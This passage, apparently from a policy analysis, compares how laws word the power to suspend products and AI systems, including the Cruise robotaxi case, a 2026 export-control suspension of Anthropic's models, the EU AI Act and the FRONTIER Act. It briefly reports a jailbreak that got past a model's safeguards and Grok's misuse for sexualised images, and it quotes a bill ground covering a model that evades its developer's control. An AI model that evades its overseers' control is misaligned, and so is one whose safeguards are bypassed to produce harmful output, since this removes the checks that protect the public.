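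A firm that objects can make its case to the FCA and refer the matter to the Upper Tribunal, a court that can consider new evidence. The tribunal can lift the requirement while it decides, but only if satisfied that this would not harm the people the requirement protects. If it disagrees with the FCA, it sends the decision back with directions. This is a fuller review than the doctors received in the phenformin case, where the judge asked only whether the Secretary's decision had a rational basis.

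The FCA uses the power every year, mostly against small firms. Many other firms accept "voluntary" requirements when the FCA makes clear that it would otherwise impose them. The FCA supervises far more firms than there are frontier AI developers, so using the power every year does not by itself show overuse.

### Do broad words lead to overuse or hesitation?

The American record gives little support to the fear that regulators will overuse broad powers. All three powers rest on words such as "hazard" or "emergency", and officials went years or decades without using them against a whole product. But this restraint came largely from habit, and the law would have allowed more frequent use. Ixchiq's manufacturer lost its licence within a day of failing to act voluntarily, although the rule had not changed. New officials can abandon an agency's habits, and companies then have to rely on the wording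 of the law and the courts.

Hesitation is easier to find, but the wording does not explain much of it. "Imminent hazard" was wide enough to cover phenformin months before the Secretary acted, and "emergency" was wide enough to cover the 737 MAX on the day of the second crash. Other parts of each power did more to slow the regulator down:

- **Who decides.** Only the Secretary can suspend a drug, whereas the head of one FDA centre suspended the vaccine. In 2021 the FCA moved decisions of this kind from a separate committee to its own senior managers so that it could act faster.
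- **How much evidence officials want.** The FAA waited for a link between two crashes that its statute did not require. For pesticides the courts do demand more. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *EPA's First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA* (2024) notes that the EPA has to meet a heightened burden to suspend in an emergency, even though the company carries the burden of keeping its registration.
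- **What else they must weigh.** The EPA has to compare a pesticide's risks with its benefits before it acts, even in an emergency, although a rough comparison is enough.
- **Whether there is an easier way.** The FDA can ask a company to withdraw a drug and avoid a legal fight.

Frequent use of an emergency power can be tolerable if each use can be reviewed quickly. The FAA also issues emergency orders against individual pilots and airlines, much more often than it grounds a type of aircraft. Recipients have 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, to decide whether there is an emergency, and the board must answer within five days. An AI law could provide the same kind of review whether it used a general ground or a list of specific violations.

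Four powers are too few to measure the effect of wording, and they differ in almost every other way, including the number of firms, the politics and the consequences of a mistake. Still, under similarly broad wording, some agencies have ordered almost no suspensions while another has ordered them regularly. A legislature worried that a regulator will fail to suspend when it should ought therefore to pay as much attention to who signs the order, and on what evidence, as to the ground for suspension.

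### Cruise

California has already suspended a deployed AI system, under rules that mix specific violations with general grounds. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had given it one permit to carry the public and separate permits to test its cars.

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian on a crossing and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

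Cruise staff met DMV officials and the highway police the next day and showed them video from the taxi's cameras. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage the department saw ended at the first stop and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the second movement. The department learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the complete video and received it on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for carrying the public and for driverless testing. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board.

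The department relied on four grounds, which it quoted in California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023):

- For the public service, the cars were "not safe for the public's operation", judging by their performance.
- Also for the public service, the manufacturer had "misrepresented any information related to safety" of its technology.
- For driverless testing, an "act or omission" by the manufacturer made the testing an unreasonable risk to the public.
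- Also for driverless testing, the manufacturer was engaging in a practice that made immediate suspension necessary for people's safety.

The second ground names a specific fault, and the others are broad. The department cited Cruise's silence about the dragging under both sets of rules. The silence was plainly an omission, but it is less clear that it "misrepresented" anything, because in the department's account of the meeting Cruise had not told the officials anything false. The broad wording also helped the department suspend the testing permit. The taxi in the crash had been operating under the other permit, but California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) for driverless testing reasoned that the test cars might behave the same way.

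Cruise insisted publicly that it had shown the DMV the full video. It then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the findings in January 2024. According to Luu's summary, Cruise's leaders and more than a hundred employees knew by the morning of October 3 that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian. They planned to play the whole video and let it "speak for itself", expecting officials to ask questions. Cruise reported that in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of the video clearly, and that its employees did not describe what was missing. OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that the video repeatedly froze.

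The two accounts are compatible, because Cruise may have tried to play the full video and the DMV may have seen only the first part. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigators found the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, but criticised a "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure. Cruise had hired the investigators, so the finding about intent should be treated with some caution. The company expressed remorse for "breaching the trust of our regulators" in a statement quoted in ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*.

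A regulator that could act only on proof of deliberate deception would have had to wait months for this evidence, and might still have lost its case. The DMV did not need that proof because the taxi's behaviour was a sufficient ground by itself. Later events supported that ground, as Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 to change how their software responded after a collision.

The suspension had no time limit. Cruise could ask for a hearing, which the department had to hold within 21 days in the case of the public service, but the order stayed in force while it waited. The company had to satisfy the department that it had corrected the deficiencies to get its permits back. Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country two days after the order. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it dismissed nine other executives and about a quarter of its staff in December.

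In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency for incomplete crash reports. In November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report, which left out the dragging, and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, and Cruise never regained its driverless permits in California. The suspension was formally temporary but had nearly the same effect as revocation. Cruise was also losing billions of dollars, so the suspension wasn't the only reason the business closed.

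### California's new rules

California has since given the DMV more options short of suspension. Regulations approved on April 28, 2026 let the department restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department can impose these restrictions when public safety requires it, which is still a general ground.

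Some of the additions are much more specific. Local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. Ignoring the order can lead to restrictions or suspension, depending on the circumstances. Since July 1, 2026, police officers can issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). These notices should give the department a record of smaller failures before it has to decide about a serious one.

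The DMV had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet in August 2023, after one of its taxis collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed. Under the new rules, the DMV can order such a restriction. This gives it less reason to hesitate, and a mistaken order harms the company less than a full suspension would. But halving the fleet would have been a poor response to the October crash, because the remaining cars would still have run the same software.

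## What happened when the US government suspended AI models without published criteria?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department suspended two AI models by sending their developer, Anthropic, a private letter. The department used export rules that the government had never applied to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Most customers lost access for 19 days. By contrast, when California suspended Cruise's permits in 2023, it published the four grounds it relied on.

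The government acted quickly, and Anthropic improved a safeguard while the models were offline. But the department had published no criteria for suspending a model, and its letter did not detail what was wrong with these two. Outsiders still can't tell whether the suspension was justified, and many people suspected retaliation because of an earlier dispute between the company and the government. The case shows the risk of suspending systems without stated criteria. It is much weaker evidence against a general ground such as "serious abuse of trust", under which a company would at least know what kind of accusation it faced.

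### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that let developers volunteer powerful models for government testing before release. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Trump had dropped a planned 90-day window after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies relative to China.

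The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This promise, which critics later accused the government of breaking, meant only that the section itself did not create a licensing system. Another section left every agency's existing legal powers unchanged, including the Commerce Department's power to require licences for exports.

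The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. The government soon found another way to pressure a developer.

### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards to stop it from helping attackers. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of trusted partners, who use it to defend against cyberattacks.

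On June 11 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, warned senior officials that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to provide information that its safeguards should have blocked. In *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*, Nolan (2026) describes several subsequent calls in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued to officials that the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

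The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before sending either model to any other country or giving any "foreign person" access, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. This covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so the licence requirement led it to suspend both models worldwide by midnight, including for Americans.

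In a letter on June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. These terms resemble the conditions of a licence, although no statute had created one and no other developer had to accept them. The new ground for suspension, a change in circumstances, was also very broad.

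### How an "is informed" letter works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, normally publishes lists of the goods and technologies that need a licence. It can also privately notify one company, through an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement starts immediately, without public consultation.

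Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of computer chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. The letters often come before a wider public rule. An exporter that receives one knows it has to stop selling to the named buyer, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world.

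Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Both are general grounds based on hazard. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the government require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

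It is much less clear that these powers cover people who use a model over the internet. The rules treat the release of technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But there has to be a release, and someone using Fable 5 sends a request and receives an answer while the model's code and weights stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model's technology.

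Earlier practice supports that view. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to a technology does not count as a release. Its rule on foreign nationals in the United States excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes derive the source code from it. According to Mayer Brown, BIS also held in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

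The government could answer that access does give away some of the technology. A foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation that Anthropic itself has warned about. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested another argument in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers, such as instructions for attacking computers, might qualify. He therefore considered the legal framework plausible on its face, though he thought it far from clear that remote use was an export. But his argument fits the letter poorly, because Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not specify any dangerous kind of answer.

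Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The government withdrew the controls a week later.

### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's account the day after the suspension. He said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks thought the flaw could give users a working cyberweapon. He said the administration had imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them after a fix, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

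Anthropic denied that the flaw was serious. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that Friday, it wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It added that the vulnerabilities it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic later tested this claim against the report by Amazon's researchers and found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability.

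The accounts agree on more than they seem to. Amodei may well have declined to withdraw the model because he considered the flaw minor. The two sides may also have been judging different things. Anthropic measured what the bypass had produced, which was unremarkable. The government may have worried more about the capabilities behind the safeguards, since Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, and one successful bypass might lead to a worse one.

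The public evidence supports Anthropic on the narrower question. The company named the models it had tested, so other researchers could check its results, while the government published no analysis. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But the company had a commercial interest in minimising the problem, and strong safeguards might still be too weak for a model this capable. Anthropic did improve its safeguards during the suspension, with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests.

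Officials gave several other reasons for the suspension. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick mentioned fears in his letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. Semafor reported that the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. It was unclear what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

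These reasons are compatible but call for different responses. Anthropic could fix a flaw in its safeguards, but it could do nothing about how quickly the government strengthened its own computers. A suspended company needs to know which problem must be solved before it can return.

### Was Anthropic singled out?

The government and Anthropic were already in a legal fight. Anthropic had refused contract terms letting the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given to an American company, according to R Street. Anthropic challenged the designation, and the dispute was still in federal court in August, according to the Center for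 American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Sacks denied that the suspension had anything to do with this dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that harder to believe by celebrating the suspension and writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the government was attacking Anthropic in particular or being extremely hawkish about national security.

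If other models could do the same things, the government also needed a reason not to suspend them. After the suspension, an unnamed official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level of capability, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. This was the closest anyone in the administration came to stating a criterion, but the official did not define the level.

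On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had judged every model by the same standard, when it had first raised its concerns with the developer, and what would lead it to lift the controls. Ted Lieu, one of the four, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* five weeks later. Published criteria for imposing controls and a short statement of reasons would have answered most of their questions in advance.

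The government's handling of OpenAI's next model provided some evidence that it treated companies equally. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a general release on July 8. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) concluded from the delay that Anthropic would not be the only company treated this way.

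The delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launch and the fairly quick end to Anthropic's suspension make retaliation less likely to be the whole explanation for what happened to Anthropic. They do not rule it out, because the delay came after critics had already complained about unequal treatment. OpenAI was also better off because no customer lost a model they relied on, though this was partly because GPT-5.6 had not yet reached the public.

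The government could have avoided some of the suspicion by giving reasons. If it had named a level of capability and published its findings in general terms, outsiders could have compared Fable 5 with its competitors. Without that information, it is hard for them to tell whether the decision was fair or vindictive.

### Speed and notice

The Commerce Department acted about a day after Amazon's warning, whereas several safety regulators have waited too long to use broad emergency powers. This speed would have been valuable if the danger was real, because a new hacking method can spread just as quickly.

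The department was fast partly because few people had to agree. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications. Kessler said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had reportedly thought highly of the safeguards.

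An agency can act quickly without acting in secret. When the Environmental Protection Agency suspended the weedkiller DCPA, it published its evidence of the danger. A security agency may have to withhold details that would help an attacker, but it can still publish a summary and show the evidence to the company. The four House members offered to attend a classified briefing if necessary.

The government also gave no advance notice. Anthropic says it had worked with the US government in the weeks before the launch to test Fable 5's safeguards, so officials could have set conditions before any customers used the model. By June 12, hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom were using it, according to the British MP Al Carns. Politicians in several countries concluded that their countries depended too much on American AI. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank,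 warned that developers may also become less open with government testers if they can lose a model after cooperating.

### A licensing system without a law

The executive order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished it in early August but declined to make it public. The Center concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice, despite the order's disclaimer.

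People with very different politics agree on that description. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary system of licensing or preapproval. R Street objects that the government discredited export controls as a policy tool by using them selectively against a company it disliked. The Center for American Progress, on the left, fears that a president could secretly favour one company, or give one political party early access to a new model. The publication Transformer accepts that the most dangerous models probably need government oversight, but it called this "the worst version" of a licensing system because it was arbitrary and came after release.

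Some of these critics accept that the government may need to stop a model. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic itself supports letting the government block unsafe models through a process set out in statute.

The strongest argument for the government is that Congress had given it no better legal tool. A company it considered credible had reported a danger, no statute dealt with suspending frontier models, and officials could use export law the same day. Just Security's analysis acknowledges that without broader safety rules, the department may have no option but to issue private orders to individual companies. Mayer Brown thinks the fear of misuse by foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, given the models'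 reported abilities. One senior official told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that Lutnick was "fixing a problem" and doing a great job.

This argument explains why the government used export law, but it does less to explain why officials gave so few reasons or did not publish the framework in August. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But publishing the criteria for an existing power would not extend that power, and it would let companies avoid some suspensions by fixing problems first.

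### Would a general ground have been any better?

The letter rested on a general ground, "unacceptable risk", and that wording helped the government stretch a rule about foreign military intelligence to cover every foreign user. This is some evidence that officials will use broad wording for purposes its drafters did not have in mind. But the rule was written for exports, and neither it nor any published federal rule on AI indicated that a flaw in a model's safeguards could lead to a worldwide suspension.

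Suppose the law had contained a ground written for AI, such as Clause A, the specimen clause that allows suspension only for "a serious abuse of trust". The government would have had to accuse Anthropic of some wrongdoing, presumably its alleged refusal to fix the flaw. Anthropic could have replied that openly disagreeing about a flaw's seriousness does not abuse anyone's trust. The clause would still have been vague, but both sides would have been arguing about the same question, and a judge could have compared the accusation with the evidence.

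A different ground, based on hazard, such as "a serious and immediate danger to the public", would have suited the government's case better. Officials could have relied on the risk of cyberattacks without claiming Anthropic had behaved badly. They would then have had to explain why the danger was serious when weaker models could produce the same results.

Neither clause would have helped much if the government could still have used export law instead. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. While BIS has those tools, carefully worded grounds for suspension in a new AI law would bind only officials who chose to use that law. The Center for American Progress therefore wants disclosure and court review to apply to any order restricting a model, whatever legal authority the government relies on.

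## How do AI laws and bills word the power?

Most AI laws that let a regulator stop a system do so only if the developer has broken a rule. In the European Union, regulators can also act against some dangerous systems whose developers have followed every rule. The leading American bills of 2026 make danger the main ground for stopping a system. A ground like "serious abuse of trust" does not appear in any of the laws or in the most detailed of the bills.

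### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. National market surveillance authorities, which also police the safety of ordinary products, supervise most AI systems. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

Article 79 covers AI systems "presenting a risk". It borrows the definition from EU product law, under which a product presents a risk if it could harm health, safety or certain other interests "to a degree which goes beyond that considered reasonable and acceptable". For AI systems, the risk has to be to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This is a general ground based on hazard, but meeting it only starts a procedure:

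1. An authority that has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk checks whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If it does not comply, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.
3. If the company doesn't do enough in that time, the authority must provisionally restrict or ban the system in its own country.
4. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified.

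A ban under Article 79 requires both a danger and a violation. Article 79 alone would not let an authority stop a dangerous system that broke no rule.

Article 82 of the EU AI Act applies when an authority has evaluated a high-risk system and found that it complies with the Act but "nevertheless presents a risk" to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. The authority must then require the company to remove the risk.

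Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and has tested, documented and supervised it as the Act requires. A year later, an authority discovers that the software gives low scores to people who took time off for cancer treatment, which nobody had thought to test for. Article 82 lets the authority make the company fix the problem even though the company complied with the Act. Under a list of violations, the authority would first have to find a rule that the company had broken.

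The article does not mention suspension. It requires the company to take "all appropriate measures" so that the system no longer presents the risk. That may mean withdrawing the system if no fix exists, but a company that can fix the software in a week may never have to. The article also sets no minimum level of seriousness, so the main protection against overuse is the Commission's review of whether the national authority's action was justified.

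A more important limit is that Article 82's general ground covers only high-risk systems, which the Act defines largely with a list. The list includes AI used in areas such as hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. A chatbot that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen would probably fall outside the list, because nobody designed it for any of those uses.

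For the model behind that chatbot, the relevant provision is Article 93. It lets the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", request three kinds of measure from the provider of a general-purpose model:

- steps to comply with the provider's duties under the Act;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" across the EU;
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

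The first item requires a violation, and the second requires a sufficiently serious hazard. The third is the most drastic and has no condition of its own. A literal reading would let the Commission have a model withdrawn whenever it considered this necessary and appropriate, which would be one of the loosest triggers in any AI law. A provider could reply that the third item is only the strongest remedy for the problems in the first two. That reading seems more sensible, since it would be odd to require serious and substantiated concern before asking for a new safeguard but not before withdrawing the model. But the text does not limit the third item in this way, and a court might have to decide.

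Under the article, these measures are requests, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding. Its enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026, so there is little practice yet to show how it interprets the third item.

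In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act, and EU lawmakers negotiated over the proposal in 2026. Its main changes were to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for many of them and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, and to move some supervision to the Commission. The delay matters for suspension even if the wording of the triggers stays the same, because Article 79 depends on a violation and a company can't violate a duty that has not begun.

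### Suspensions under other laws

Governments had already stopped several chatbots before these powers were available, using laws written for other purposes.

Italy's data protection authority made the first well-known order, against ChatGPT, on March 30, 2023. European data protection law lets an authority impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban" on the use of personal data. The order listed several apparent violations: OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages, and ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people. OpenAI blocked Italian users. The authority then published a list of changes it wanted, OpenAI made enough of them, and the service returned on April 28.

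The same authority acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on January 30, 2025. It had asked the two companies behind it what data they collected and where they stored it. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority considered this answer completely insufficient and immediately restricted their use of Italians' data. The apparent breaches included poor cooperation and inadequate information for users.

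In January 2026, three countries blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after users had it turn ordinary photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked it first, on January 10. Its communications ministry called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity, and relied on rules that make online platforms responsible for prohibited content. Malaysia followed a day later. Its regulator cited repeated misuse of Grok to make obscene and non-consensual images, and said the company had answered its notices mostly by pointing to user reporting tools. The Philippines also blocked Grok that month, over similar images. All three restored access within about three weeks, after the company promised further safeguards.

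These cases show that regulators can act quickly on specific violations. OpenAI knew what it had to change, whereas officials gave several different reasons for suspending Anthropic's models in June 2026. The DeepSeek order was less successful in this respect because the companies denied that the authority had any power over them.

But each regulator had to describe its concern in the terms of the law it already had. That worked for Grok, since existing laws against obscene images covered what it had done. It worked less well for ChatGPT, because many people in 2023 worried about what such systems might do to jobs, education or security, and data protection law covered none of that. If a model were dangerous only because it was good at attacking computers, an authority looking for a privacy violation would either find nothing or suspend the model for a reason that had little to do with the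 danger.

### China and South Korea

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, base suspension on violations and add a test of seriousness. If a provider breaks the measures and no other law sets a penalty, officials can warn it, criticise it publicly and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or if the circumstances are "serious", they can order it to suspend the service.

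This sequence is sensible for most violations because a company that corrects a small mistake keeps its service, and officials can act without waiting when a case is serious. Neither specimen clause allows both.

The Chinese threshold, however, gives companies little certainty because the duties behind it are so broad. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that harms the country's image. The trigger for suspension is a violation of the law, and officials can read almost any political answer as a violation, so a vague suspension clause would add little to their power.

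South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. The Minister of Science and ICT can investigate a suspected breach and, after finding one, order the company to stop or correct it. The company must stop the violation, but not necessarily the whole system. If a company fails to tell users that they are dealing with AI, for example, it can comply by adding a notice. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised at least a year's grace before imposing any fines.

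The Korean power is very unlikely to cause a wrongful suspension, but it is weak against a dangerous model. If the developer has met all its duties, there is no violation to stop. A developer that has broken the rules would face a fine that is trivial next to the revenue from a successful model.

### California and New York

Neither of the two American states with laws on frontier models gave anyone the power to suspend a model. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that published an honest report describing a very dangerous model could still release the model the same day without breaking the law.

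New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature originally passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion of damage. This was a standard, much like the one in Diver's example of pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident". The Attorney General would have enforced it by suing, so a judge rather than a regulator would have ultimately decided what was unreasonable.

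Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. The 2026 amendments removed the ban and replaced much of the text with wording close to California's. They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Companies had lobbied against the original bill, and Hochul wanted New York's rules to match California's. We can't judge from either reason whether the standard would have worked. A developer would have found it hard to know in advance which risks were unreasonable, but it would at least have had to decide whether a model's risks were unreasonable before each release.

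The retreat was part of a wider shift in state bills towards transparency and away from liability, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes partly to the fight over SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024. Disclosure is easier to agree on than who may stop a model and when, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

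In November 2026 California announced proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If legislators adopt a shutdown power, they will have to define what triggers it, which SB 53 does not do.

### "Imminent catastrophic risk" in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has the most carefully worded federal trigger. Three House Republicans and three House Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced it on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as H.R. 9925 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

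In the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model if its development, deployment or internal use "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Those words look like a general ground, but the bill's definitions turn them into something closer to a list. A catastrophic risk is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

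- it gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or a user.

The trigger does not require fault. If an honest developer's model turned out to be able to teach an amateur to make a pathogen, the trigger would apply as soon as the danger was foreseeable, and the Secretary would not have to wait for anyone to die. Neither specimen clause works in that case. The trigger also covers a model that a company uses only internally, so lawyers would not have to argue about whether it had been "deployed".

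The word "imminent" limits the power less than it seems to. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must be present or impending, but the disaster itself can be further off. If a model released today could foreseeably help someone build a weapon in three years, the risk arguably exists today and so is "present". Judge Corcoran read "imminent hazard" broadly in the phenformin case, but he still compared the time until serious harm with the time the ordinary procedure would take. The bill includes no such comparison. A court might read one into it, because otherwise "imminent" would add almost nothing, but the drafters could easily have said how soon the harm must be likely.

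Its other words also leave room for dispute, as the case of Claude Fable 5 illustrates. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same software vulnerabilities. Under the bill, a risk does not count if it comes from information available in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". The Commerce Department could point out that the other sources were all foundation models, so this exception would not apply. But the first item on the list covers only help "that is not publicly available", and Anthropic could answer that anything a competitor's model offers to the public is publicly available. The department would also have to explain how minor vulnerabilities could foreseeably lead to $1 billion of damage. Lawyers would still disagree about these questions, but evidence could help to answer them.

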